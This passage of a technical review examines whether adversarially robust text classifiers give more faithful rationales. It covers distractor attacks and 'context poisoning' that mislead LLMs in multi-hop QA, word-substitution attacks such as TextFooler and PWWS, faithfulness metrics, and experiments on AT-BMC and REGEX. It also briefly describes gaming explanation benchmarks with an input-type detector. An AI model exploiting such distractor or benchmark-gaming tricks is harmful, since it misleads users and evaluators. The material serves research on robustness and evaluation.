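*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added fake paragraphs to questions that require facts from more than one passage. The paragraphs contained an alternative chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. On a sample of 250 questions, GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

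Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Lost in the Noise*, comparing irrelevant documents with distractors that an LLM wrote for each question. The table shows accuracy on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several sources.

| | MultihopRAG: no distractor | Random document | Written distractor | Musique: no distractor | Random document | Written distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
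| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.0% | 74.0% | 31.0% | 82.0% | 73.7% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.8% | 66.0% | 29.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 16.2% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest accuracy without distractors on both collections, but written distractors lowered its accuracy by about 50 points on each. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost far less. High accuracy on clean questions therefore does not guarantee resistance to distractors, though these models are from 2025 and later ones may behave differently.

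These falls may not all be failures to read carefully. Jia and Liang's workers removed any sentence that contradicted the correct answer, whereas the filter Lee and colleagues describe removed distractors that could help the model. If some of the remaining distractors state a wrong answer to the same question, the model has two conflicting sources, and choosing the wrong one is a different error from mistaking NBC for ABC.

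How closely a distractor resembles the evidence seems to matter more than how much text it adds. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) used 50 distractors throughout and varied how many copied the evidence sentence with only the number changed. Accuracy was 100% with none of these close copies, 67% with one and 33% with two. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the 33% could easily be anywhere from 15% to 58%, but the fall from 100% to 33% is too large to be chance. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the proportion of hard distractors in long inputs. Much of the total loss in accuracy had occurred by the time they made up a tenth of the distracting text.

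Even an unrelated sentence can affect a model's prediction. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", which lowered the score for "Berlin" as the next word by 1.1, compared with 2.6 for a false statement that the capital is Munich. In five open models released between 2019 and 2024, they traced part of the effect to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Preventing about ten heads per model from taking information from the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average and largely preserved the benefit of useful context. A model's sensitivity to irrelevant text is therefore at least partly separable from its ability to use evidence.

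Lee and colleagues tried to train that ability directly by giving a small model, also from the Qwen3 family, extra reward for identifying the helpful information in its reasoning. With random documents, its average score across eleven tests rose from 35.7 to 55.5, compared with 38.1 when they rewarded only correct answers. With written distractors, it rose from 24.6 to 33.4, but accuracy on MultihopRAG and Musique improved by just three points each. These results suggest that learning to find the relevant source is much easier when the distractors are off topic.

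### Which evidence did the model use?

A synonym swap rewords the evidence without moving it. If the label flips, the tester learns that the wording mattered, but not whether the classifier was relying on the right part of the text. A distractor adds competing evidence. On SQuAD, the wrong answer usually shows which sentence it came from, so Jia and Liang could trace 96.6% of the failures to the added sentence.

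The opposite test adds a sentence that states the right answer. Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019), in *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, ran it on multiple-choice questions from English exams, using Jia and Liang's rules to turn each question and its answer into a statement. Five models of the time scored between 41.8% and 44.1% on the original passages. With the answer stated at the end of the passage, none improved by more than 1.6 points. When the statement replaced the whole passage, four of the five still scored below 48%.

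Differences between the tasks can explain why models relied on a false sentence in one test and ignored a true one in the other. A SQuAD model has to pick words from the passage, so matching the question's words is a useful shortcut. A model that chooses among four given options can do better than chance from patterns in the question and the options, and may hardly need the passage. The models in both tests failed to reliably use the sentence that a person would consider decisive.

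A correct answer is less informative than a wrong one. The retrained BiDAF did well on AddSent, apparently because it had learned to skip the last sentence, which it could have done without getting any better at recognizing evidence. A tester therefore has to vary the distractor's position and content before concluding that a model has found the right sentence.

Distractors are also useful for testing rationales, and researchers have used them against rationale-first models, which select a rationale and then predict from it alone. A person asked to mark the evidence for the correct answer would choose the sentence about Elway. But adding the distractor changed BiDAF's answer to "Jeff Dean", so a faithful rationale for that answer has to include the distractor. A rationale that marks only the sentence about Elway would be plausible but unfaithful.

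## Why might a robust classifier give more faithful rationales?

A sentiment classifier returns only a label, which doesn't show which words it depended on. The standard faithfulness scores therefore measure how the classifier's output changes when some words are removed. One argument that robust classifiers should do well on these scores also starts from removing words.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

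DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness with two scores. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class for the full text x. Let r be the rationale and x∖r the text without it. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative. It gives the rationale alone 0.90 and the rest of the review 0.30. Sufficiency is the fall from 0.95 to 0.90, which is only 0.05, so the rationale is almost enough to support the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness is the fall from 0.95 to 0.30, which is 0.65, so the rest of the review gives the prediction little support. A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Either score is negative when removing words makes the classifier more confident.

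A rationale can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because it may leave out other words that also support the label. Length also affects the scores, since a rationale containing the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of 0. For attribution methods, DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens as rationales and average the scores.

On film reviews, rationales made of randomly chosen tokens, included for comparison, had a sufficiency of 0.330 and a comprehensiveness of 0.058. LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text, had a sufficiency of 0.093 and a comprehensiveness of 0.187. Ranking tokens by attention, the weights that the network gives them, produced more plausible rationales than LIME, in that they agreed much better with human marks, but their comprehensiveness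 was only 0.129.

Some papers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, also normalize both scores. If b is the fall in probability when every token is removed, and negative falls count as zero, their formulas simplify to

normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / b

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / b

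If the classifier in the example gives an empty text 0.20, b is 0.75 and the scores are 0.93 and 0.87. A sufficiency of 0.93 would be terrible on the original scale, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

### Curvature and gradients

Many attribution methods use the gradient g of the classifier's output f with respect to the word vectors. If removing or replacing words moves the vectors by δ, the gradient predicts that the output will change by g · δ, the same kind of estimate that HotFlip uses. The more the function curves, the less reliable the estimate is, but its error has a limit:

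|f(x + δ) − f(x) − g · δ| ≤ (λ/2) ‖δ‖²

Here λ limits how fast the gradient changes, so moving the vectors by a distance d changes the gradient by at most λd. Adding up these changes from x to x + δ gives the formula. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) uses this limit to define when an attribution is robust.

Suppose the gradient predicts that removing "dull" will lower the output by 0.30, and that the removal moves the word's vector by a distance of 1. If λ is 0.4, the actual drop could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. If λ is 0.1, it must be between 0.25 and 0.35. Training with perturbed word vectors or a gradient penalty can reduce λ, because a gradient that must stay small everywhere near a text can change less. Gradient-based rationales would then describe the classifier more accurately.

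This argument is sound for small changes, but faithfulness tests make large ones. Each word has its own vector, so if removing a word moves its vector by 1, removing k words gives ‖δ‖² = k. Even with λ at 0.1, the inequality allows an error of up to 2 when 40 words are removed, which is more than the full range of a probability. The true error may be far smaller, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

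Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, depends less on the gradient at a single point. It averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a text made up entirely of mask tokens, to the real text. The score for input i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

When a classifier is nearly linear, the gradient at x is almost the same as the average gradient used by Integrated Gradients, so low curvature should help the simple gradient method more than it helps Integrated Gradients.

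Low curvature is also different from robustness. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its gradient predicts every change in its score exactly. But a tiny change can still flip its label if the text is close to the boundary between the classes. The argument therefore supports training methods that make the classifier smoother, whether or not they lower the attack success rate.

### Evidence from images

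The idea that robust models are easier to explain comes largely from research on image classification, which Li and colleagues cite as background to their work on text. One work they cite is *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness* (2021), a KDD tutorial by Anupam Datta and others. It attributes many apparent faults in explanations to a lack of robustness in the model, and offers one reason based on geometry and another based on the features the model uses. It summarizes existing research and reports no new experiments.

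Researchers had noticed that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, while those of robust classifiers show recognizable parts of the picture. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier that labels an image x by the sign of x · z. Its gradient is z, and the shortest distance from x to an image with the other label is

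ρ(x) = |x · z| / ‖z‖

For an image with only two pixels, x = (3, 4), the distance is 4 if z points along the second pixel, in the direction (0, 1), and 5, the largest possible, if z points in the same direction as the image. The right-hand side of the formula also measures how closely the gradient lines up with the image, so in this simple case a more robust classifier must have a gradient that looks more like the image.

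Etmann and colleagues tested whether the relationship also holds for neural networks, which aren't linear. They trained networks with gradient penalties of different strengths on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs). The median alignment between gradient and image rose with the median robustness on both, although it levelled off for the digits. But within a single ImageNet model, alignment and robustness were not visibly correlated across photographs. A robust model may therefore have clearer gradients on average, even if its most robust predictions don't have the clearest ones.

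A gradient that resembles the picture is also better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because rescaling or shifting the pixel values changes the alignment. The problem is worse for text, because word vectors are lists of numbers the model learned, and a reader gains nothing from a gradient that resembles them.

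Wang and colleagues make the geometric argument in a form that is closer to faithfulness. In a linear classifier, the direction at right angles to the boundary shows exactly which changes affect the label. A network has many pieces of boundary, and the gradient at x may not match the nearest one. If x′ is the closest point on the boundary, and n is the gradient there, they show that

‖n − g‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

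as long as λ limits the change in the gradient over that distance. Smoother models should therefore have gradients that describe the nearest boundary better. But a robust model also has a more distant boundary. If training halves λ and doubles the distance, the limit on the error stays the same.

In the experiments, the two gradients did become much closer. The distance between them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was 59.9 for an ordinary model and 1.23 for a robust one. On ImageNet, it fell from 8.48 to between 0.41 and 2.25, depending on the training. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so Wang and colleagues evidently didn't scale the gradients to a common length. Robust models usually have smaller gradients, which would bring the two closer even if their directions didn't change.

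### Fewer incidental words

The tutorial's other reason is that changing incidental details of the training texts while keeping their labels discourages the classifier from relying on those details. The classifier should then base its decision on fewer words, so a short rationale can include most of them.

Three invented classifiers illustrate the effect on the scores. Each classifies "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden" by giving every word some points towards "negative" and converting the total s into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−s). The rationale is "dull" and "wooden".

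| | Also uses incidental words | Relies on two words | Uses all nine words equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for "dull" and "wooden" | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| Points for the other seven words | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.33 |
| Probability, full text | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability, rationale alone | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Probability, rest of the text | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.09 | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
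| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

Both scores are better for the second classifier than for the first because two words now account for most of the decision, which helps someone who wants a short, faithful rationale. The attribution method is no more accurate than before, since the points measure each word's influence exactly in all three cases.

Robust training could also make a classifier more like the one in the third column. Suppose an attacker can replace two words with neutral ones. Replacing "dull" and "wooden" leaves the second classifier at 0.52, close to changing its prediction, whereas the third stays at 0.91 whichever two words the attacker chooses. The third classifier is by far the hardest to attack, but it has the worst scores. Attacks such as TextFooler replace the most important words first, so training against them may make a model base its decision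 on more words.

The effect of training on rationales should therefore depend on which words it changes. Altering names and numbers encourages the model to ignore them, while replacing opinion words encourages it to rely on other words, which may be worse evidence. Neither kind of training necessarily removes a misleading association in the data. For example, a classifier that treats "DVD" as a sign of negative sentiment can learn to treat "disc" the same way.

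### Stability when words disappear

The simplest argument is that removing words is a perturbation, so if a classifier's output changes little under perturbation, p(r) stays close to p(x) and sufficiency improves.

A classifier that tolerates deletions can score well on sufficiency with any rationale, including a bad one. For example, a classifier that answers "negative" with the same confidence whatever it reads has a perfect sufficiency of 0 for every rationale. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, because removing the rationale makes no difference. A model that tolerates any deletion can't have high comprehensiveness, which requires its confidence to fall when the important words are removed.

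Random rationales can be used to check for this effect. When Li and colleagues applied their robust training method, REGEX, the normalized sufficiency of random tokens rose in five of six tests on the kind of text used in training, in one case from 0.25 to 0.55. Random tokens don't explain a prediction any better after robust training, so at least part of a rise in sufficiency can come from the classifier's greater tolerance of missing words. Testers should therefore compare how much higher each rationale scores than random tokens on the same model.

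Confidence can also distort both scores. In the first example of this section, the classifier gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. Raina and colleagues' low temperature makes a classifier harder to attack without changing any of its answers. At a temperature of 0.1, these probabilities would become almost exactly 1, 1 and 0. Sufficiency would improve from 0.05 to nearly 0 and comprehensiveness from 0.65 to nearly 1, although each text would keep its label and the rationale would contain the same words.

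Extreme confidence can also lower comprehensiveness. If the classifier had given the rest of the text a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.30, the low temperature would have reduced the fall from 0.35 to about 0.02. Still, a difference between two classifiers' scores is weak evidence about their rationales unless the classifiers have comparable confidence.

### The erasure problem

A text with most of its words missing is very different from the texts in the training data. If the prediction changes, the missing words may have been important, or the classifier may be unreliable on such unusual input.

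*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. To test whether the sky matters, someone covers it with a uniform color. The prediction may change because no training image had such a patch, even if the classifier never used the sky to tell the animals apart.

In text, a word's measured importance can depend on arbitrary details of training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a hypothetical BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with BERT's mask token, which never appeared in this training. The model's output for the mask therefore depends largely on its starting weights and the random seed, and so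 does the importance assigned to the word.

Hase and colleagues concede that, for one trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the change in output. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data, and they call an explanation socially misaligned if it conveys a different kind of information.

A rationale's faithfulness score could also depend on how the tester removes words. When Hase and colleagues removed random words from short film reviews, setting the words' vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with the mask token did.

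To fix this, they also train the classifier on incomplete texts. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, with the original label. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts and an average of 0.7 points less accurate on complete ones. The training also directly tests the argument from stability, because it makes a classifier robust to exactly the change that the scores use.

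The table compares ordinary BERT models with models trained this way. Its values are in percentage points of probability. Hase and colleagues obtained the rationales with Integrated Gradients and with a search that tries different sets of tokens and keeps changes that improve the score.

| | Sufficiency, Integrated Gradients | Comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients | Sufficiency, search | Comprehensiveness, search |
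|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | 43.8 → 32.9 | 34.0 → 43.2 | −1.7 → 14.2 | 88.0 → 86.2 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 20.8 → 9.1 | 16.8 → 12.2 | −1.2 → −3.5 | 72.8 → 47.8 |
| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 1.2 → −3.0 | 26.5 → 20.9 | −20.8 → −20.3 | 56.3 → 38.7 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 9.7 → 5.0 | 17.8 → 13.7 | −2.0 → −3.7 | 37.7 → 24.1 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 13.2 → 4.7 | 15.5 → 11.8 | −10.2 → −9.8 | 40.0 → 27.0 |

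With Integrated Gradients, sufficiency improved on all five datasets, but comprehensiveness got worse on four. We would expect this pattern if the classifiers had simply become more tolerant of missing words. The entailment dataset is an exception, since both scores improved there.

With the search, comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets, by up to 25 points. Searching for the words whose removal most lowers a classifier's confidence is much like attacking it by deletion, and the search can lower a fragile classifier's confidence further. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that a model's confidence is easier to push to 0 or 1 when incomplete texts are unfamiliar to the model. They think it is a mistake to prefer the ordinary models for their better scores. By the same reasoning, a robust classifier can score worse than a fragile one even if its rationales are no less faithful.

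Someone who wants good scores can also exploit the difference between complete and incomplete texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) combined classifiers with a procedure that uses a detector to tell the test's different kinds of input apart. On the clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random ones from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2. Good behavior on incomplete texts therefore doesn't prove that a rationale explains the prediction on the complete text.

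### Robustness to the right deletions

Bhalla and colleagues accept that a classifier's prediction should not be stable under every deletion. In an image of a camel, they want the prediction to stay the same when the sky is removed but change when the camel is removed. Ordinary adversarial robustness instead concerns small changes to every part of the input.

They divide an input into a signal, which carries all the information about the correct label, and a distractor, which carries none. Unlike the sentences that Jia and Liang added, this distractor needn't mislead anyone. An attribution in their theory is the smallest set of features that keeps the output nearly unchanged when random values from a chosen distribution replace all the other features. For text, this would roughly be the shortest rationale with a sufficiency close to 0.

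They prove that this attribution recovers the signal exactly under three conditions. The classifier must make the best possible predictions from the data. It must be robust to the chosen way of replacing features, in the sense that no other way would give smaller attributions on average. The signal must not be redundant, meaning no smaller part of it carries the same information about the label.

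Reviews often don't meet the last condition. When any one of several complaints is enough to settle the label, the smallest sufficient rationale contains only one of them. The signal contains them all, because any complaint left out would put information about the label in the distractor. So even a perfectly robust classifier could produce a rationale that omits most of the evidence.

Bhalla and colleagues also use "faithful" in a narrower sense. They regard an attribution as wrong if it marks features that carry no information about the label. But if a badly trained classifier reacts to the sky, marking the sky correctly describes what the classifier does. Making it robust to changes in the sky would change the classifier and so give it a more sensible explanation, without describing the old one any better. Their definition also treats sand as part of the signal when it happens to appear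 with most camels, and would treat "DVD" in the film reviews the same way.

To apply the theory, Bhalla and colleagues developed Distractor Erasure Tuning, which alternates between estimating the important features and retraining the model to give the same output when the other features are removed. The retraining also keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original. They report that the resulting attributions matched approximate ground truths on image datasets. A text classifier would need the same selective training, and a short rationale could easily lead it to discard useful evidence along with the distractors.

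### Stable predictions and stable attributions

A classifier can keep its prediction while its attribution changes completely. Suppose its output depends on one input value as f(x) = 0.9 + 0.01 sin(100x). The output stays between 0.89 and 0.91, so no change to x can flip the label. But the gradient is cos(100x), which goes from 1 to −1 when x moves by only about 0.03. A gradient-based method would score the input as strong evidence for the label at one of these points and strong evidence against it at the other.

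*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) gives the example of two patients with the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis. A doctor would expect a program to give similar reasons for both, but earlier research had found that small changes to an input can greatly change an explanation. The paper connects the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the model. As the sine function shows, stable explanations require a smooth gradient as well as a stable prediction. An attack success rate doesn't measure the gradient or how it changes.

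A stable attribution can be unfaithful too. A method that always marks the first three words gives the same rationale for a review and a reworded version of it, whatever the classifier does. And if a synonym swap makes the classifier rely on different words to reach the same label, a faithful rationale has to change as well. So when two rationales differ, a tester has to remove words from both versions to find out whether the attribution method failed or the classifier used different evidence.

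## Do robustly trained classifiers give better rationales in experiments?

The evidence for a link comes mainly from two papers by overlapping teams. In the first, from 2021, adversarial training brought a model's rationales closer to the words that people mark. In the second, from 2023, robust training improved faithfulness scores. Results from other experiments conflict on how general the effect is.

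### AT-BMC and human marks

Li and colleagues built AT-BMC to classify a text and extract a rationale at the same time. BERT turns the text into vectors, which two components then share. A linear classifier predicts the label, and a tagger decides for each word whether it belongs in the rationale. The tagger also receives the label, so it can look for evidence that supports it. Training maximizes

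log p(y | x) + log p(e | y, x)

where y is the label and e is the string of 0s and 1s that marks the human rationale. The second term applies only to texts that annotators have marked.

"AT" stands for adversarial training, which has two parts. The first adds an altered copy of each marked text, with different names, places or numbers outside the rationale. An edit of this kind made an ordinary BERT change its answer about *The Saint Takes Over*. The second part perturbs the word vectors with projected gradient descent and also penalizes any change in the class probabilities. The perturbations have a maximum length of 0.00001, almost certainly far less than the distance between two synonyms, so they smooth the model more than they prepare it for word swaps.

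"BMC" stands for boundary match constraint. It trains the model to find the first and last words of each rationale and match them up, and does not involve attacks. In "this film is interesting and inspiring", for example, the rationale starts at "interesting" and ends at "inspiring".

Li and colleagues tested AT-BMC on film reviews and on MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. The table shows accuracy and token F1, which measures the overlap between the extracted words and the words annotators marked.

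| | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: token F1 | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AT-BMC | 94.0% | 50.6 | 67.7% | 57.3 |
| Without altered copies | 93.5% | 48.0 | 66.6% | 55.5 |
| Without perturbed vectors | 93.6% | 48.1 | 63.6% | 55.5 |
| Without either | 93.1% | 47.7 | 63.9% | 54.7 |
| Without the boundary constraint | 93.8% | 47.4 | 67.2% | 55.7 |

Removing all the adversarial training lowered token F1 by 2.9 points on film reviews and 2.6 on MultiRC. The standard deviation across three training runs was about half a point, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Extra data can't fully explain the benefit of adversarial training. The altered copies roughly double the number of marked training texts, but without the perturbed vectors they raised F1 by only 0.4 points on film reviews.

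Robustness isn't necessary for a higher F1 either. The boundary constraint raised F1 by 3.2 points on film reviews, and replacing BERT with the larger RoBERTa model added another 9.0.

### Why token F1 doesn't measure faithfulness

Token F1 measures plausibility. AT-BMC's classifier reads the whole text and predicts the label without using the tagger's output. The tagger could therefore match the annotators' marks perfectly and still leave out the word that decided the label, such as "DVD" in the earlier example.

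The review of *The Saint Takes Over*, Li and colleagues' opening example, has the same problem. A tagger that selected exactly the words humans marked would get a perfect score on both the original and the altered version, although those words can't explain why BERT called one positive and the other negative.

*ICE* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of faithfulness for language models, measured how faithfulness correlates with agreement with human rationales on a textual entailment dataset. The correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04 for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, so at least on that task, a rationale's F1 was almost no help in predicting its faithfulness.

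Li and colleagues also asked two annotators whether the extracted rationales were relevant to the labels. The annotators judged 45 of 50 relevant on one dataset and 47 of 50 on the other, compared with 39 and 42 for a model without the boundary constraint. These judgements again measure plausibility, and the comparison tests the boundary constraint rather than adversarial training.

Token F1 is an imperfect measure of plausibility because annotators can leave out good evidence. In one case, AT-BMC extracted "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", but the annotator had marked only the first. Li and colleagues attributed 24% of the 50 errors they examined to incomplete or inadequate annotations.

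### The success rates reported for AT-BMC

Li and colleagues attacked AT-BMC and an ordinary BERT on 100 film reviews. They report that PWWS had a success rate of 96.67% against BERT and 26.92% against AT-BMC, and that accuracy after the attack was 3% for BERT and 38% for AT-BMC. The two AT-BMC figures are inconsistent, because a classifier that was about 94% accurate and then withstood nearly three quarters of the attacks would have an after-attack accuracy well above 38%.

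Rearranging the formula for the success rate gives the accuracy before the attack:

A = R / (1 − ASR) = 38% / (1 − 0.2692) = 52%

The two figures are therefore consistent only if AT-BMC classified 52 of the 100 reviews correctly before the attack and PWWS then made it misclassify 14 of those. But AT-BMC's test accuracy in the same table is 93.97%, and a classifier that accurate would almost never misclassify 48 of 100 randomly chosen reviews.

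The other two attacks also imply 52 reviews:

| | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT: after-attack accuracy | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| Ordinary BERT: ASR | 98.9% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AT-BMC: after-attack accuracy | 22% | 38% | 38% |
| AT-BMC: published ASR | 57.7% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| AT-BMC: reviews attacked, as implied by the two rows above | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AT-BMC: ASR if 94 reviews were attacked | 76.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |

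The problem affects only AT-BMC's figures. The figures for ordinary BERT imply that 90 reviews were attacked, which matches its stated accuracy of 90%. The figures for a third model, by Pruthi and colleagues, imply that 92 to 94 were attacked, which is close to its stated accuracy of 93.2%.

The cause of the mismatch is unknown. If the after-attack accuracies are right and AT-BMC classified 94 reviews correctly before the attack, the success rate of PWWS fell by 37 percentage points, not 70. If AT-BMC classified only 52 correctly, it did hardly better than guessing on this sample, and a low attack success rate is unimpressive. Either way, it kept far more correct answers under attack than ordinary BERT did, so the gain in robustness is probably real but much smaller than the reported figure suggests.

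Adversarial training may not fully explain AT-BMC's robustness. The model by Pruthi and colleagues also predicts labels and extracts rationales, and Li and colleagues suggest that learning both tasks made it more robust. Its accuracy was 31% under TextBugger, close enough to AT-BMC's 38% that the difference could be chance, but only 4% under PWWS.

The attacks tested the full AT-BMC but none of the versions with parts removed. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training raised token F1, but not how much it improved the model's robustness.

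### REGEX and faithfulness scores

Three of the same researchers tested faithfulness more directly with REGEX. Li and colleagues trained BERT with two robustness terms, virtual adversarial training and an input-gradient penalty. They added explanation-guided training, which works in three steps:

1. Integrated Gradients scores each word of a training text.
2. The procedure makes a copy of the text with the lowest-scoring 15% of words masked.
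3. Training pushes the model's attention on both versions towards the Integrated Gradients scores.

They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness on six collections of reviews, using five attribution methods and a control that scored words at random. The table shows two of the methods and the control, with ordinary BERT before each arrow and REGEX after it. Both scores are normalized, so higher is better.

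| | Sufficiency: random | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | Comprehensiveness: random | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.62 |
| Yelp | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.82 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.16 → 0.63 |
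| Amazon: digital music | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.31 → 0.66 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.10 → 0.21 |
| Amazon: groceries | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.27 → 0.52 | 0.19 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.52 |
| Amazon: instruments | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.29 → 0.56 |

The abstract claims an improvement "in all settings". That is true of sufficiency here, which rose in all 30 combinations of dataset and attribution method, but comprehensiveness fell in seven, all on the Amazon reviews. Li and colleagues acknowledge decreases for attention and Integrated Gradients on some datasets.

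The random control again suggests that the classifier became more tolerant of missing words. On the groceries reviews, sufficiency with Integrated Gradients rose from 0.27 to 0.52, but random words scored 0.55. Rationales that do no better than chance are not rare. In *ICE*, attributions had a win rate below 50% in 18 of 56 English tests that deleted words, and the paper calls these anti-faithful.

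The results for DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with a reference value, are more convincing. On Yelp, its comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.63, while the score for random words fell slightly. If the classifier had only become more tolerant of missing words, both scores would have fallen. The REGEX classifier probably bases its decisions on fewer words than ordinary BERT does, and DeepLift finds many of them.

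Li and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the rationales alone. When DeepLift chose the top 10% of words in each Yelp review, the new classifier had an F1 of 97.1 with rationales from REGEX and 93.6 with those from ordinary BERT. When Integrated Gradients chose the words, the F1 was slightly lower for REGEX (71.2) than for BERT (71.9). This test measures how much the selected words reveal about the label, not whether the original classifier relied on them.

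REGEX rationales also depended less on the random starting weights. Li and colleagues trained four copies of each model and compared their rationales, which were the 25% of words that scaled attention ranked highest. The number of words shared by two copies' rationales, divided by the number in either, averaged 0.49 for REGEX and 0.36 for ordinary BERT. Two random selections would average about 0.14. But two copies can have similar rationales that aren't faithful.

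### Which part of REGEX improved the scores?

Explanation-guided training resembles the sufficiency test, because both remove words with low attribution scores. REGEX could therefore have scored better only because it had been trained on similar texts. To check this, Li and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested each version on the film review sentences.

| | DeepLift: sufficiency | DeepLift: comprehensiveness | Random words: sufficiency | Random words: comprehensiveness |
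|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Explanation-guided training only | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Robustness terms only | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Full REGEX | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Full REGEX without the gradient penalty | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Full REGEX without virtual adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

With DeepLift, the robustness terms alone produced at least 70% of the improvement in each score. Explanation-guided training alone produced none of it, so practice with masked words can't explain the result. Random words also scored lower with the robustness terms than with ordinary BERT, which rules out greater tolerance of missing words on this dataset. These results are the best evidence in either paper that robust training can make attributions more faithful.

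However, there are reasons to be cautious about the better faithfulness scores of the version with only the robustness terms. It was a worse classifier than ordinary BERT, with an F1 of 85.2 compared with about 90, and its results varied much more between training runs. Differences in confidence could also have affected the faithfulness scores.

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a simple link between robustness and faithfulness. Models given explanation-guided training with only one of the robustness terms had lower sufficiency than ordinary BERT. Li and colleagues suggest that the two terms interact, that the scores are noisy and that incomplete texts are unfamiliar to the models. They recommend repeating the test on other datasets.

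*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a test that masks words is valid only if the model was trained on similarly masked texts. By this standard, the sufficiency test suits REGEX somewhat better than ordinary BERT. But REGEX masks 15% of the words in training, while the test removes 50% to 99%, so most of the test's inputs still differ from the texts REGEX was trained on.

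### How robust is REGEX?

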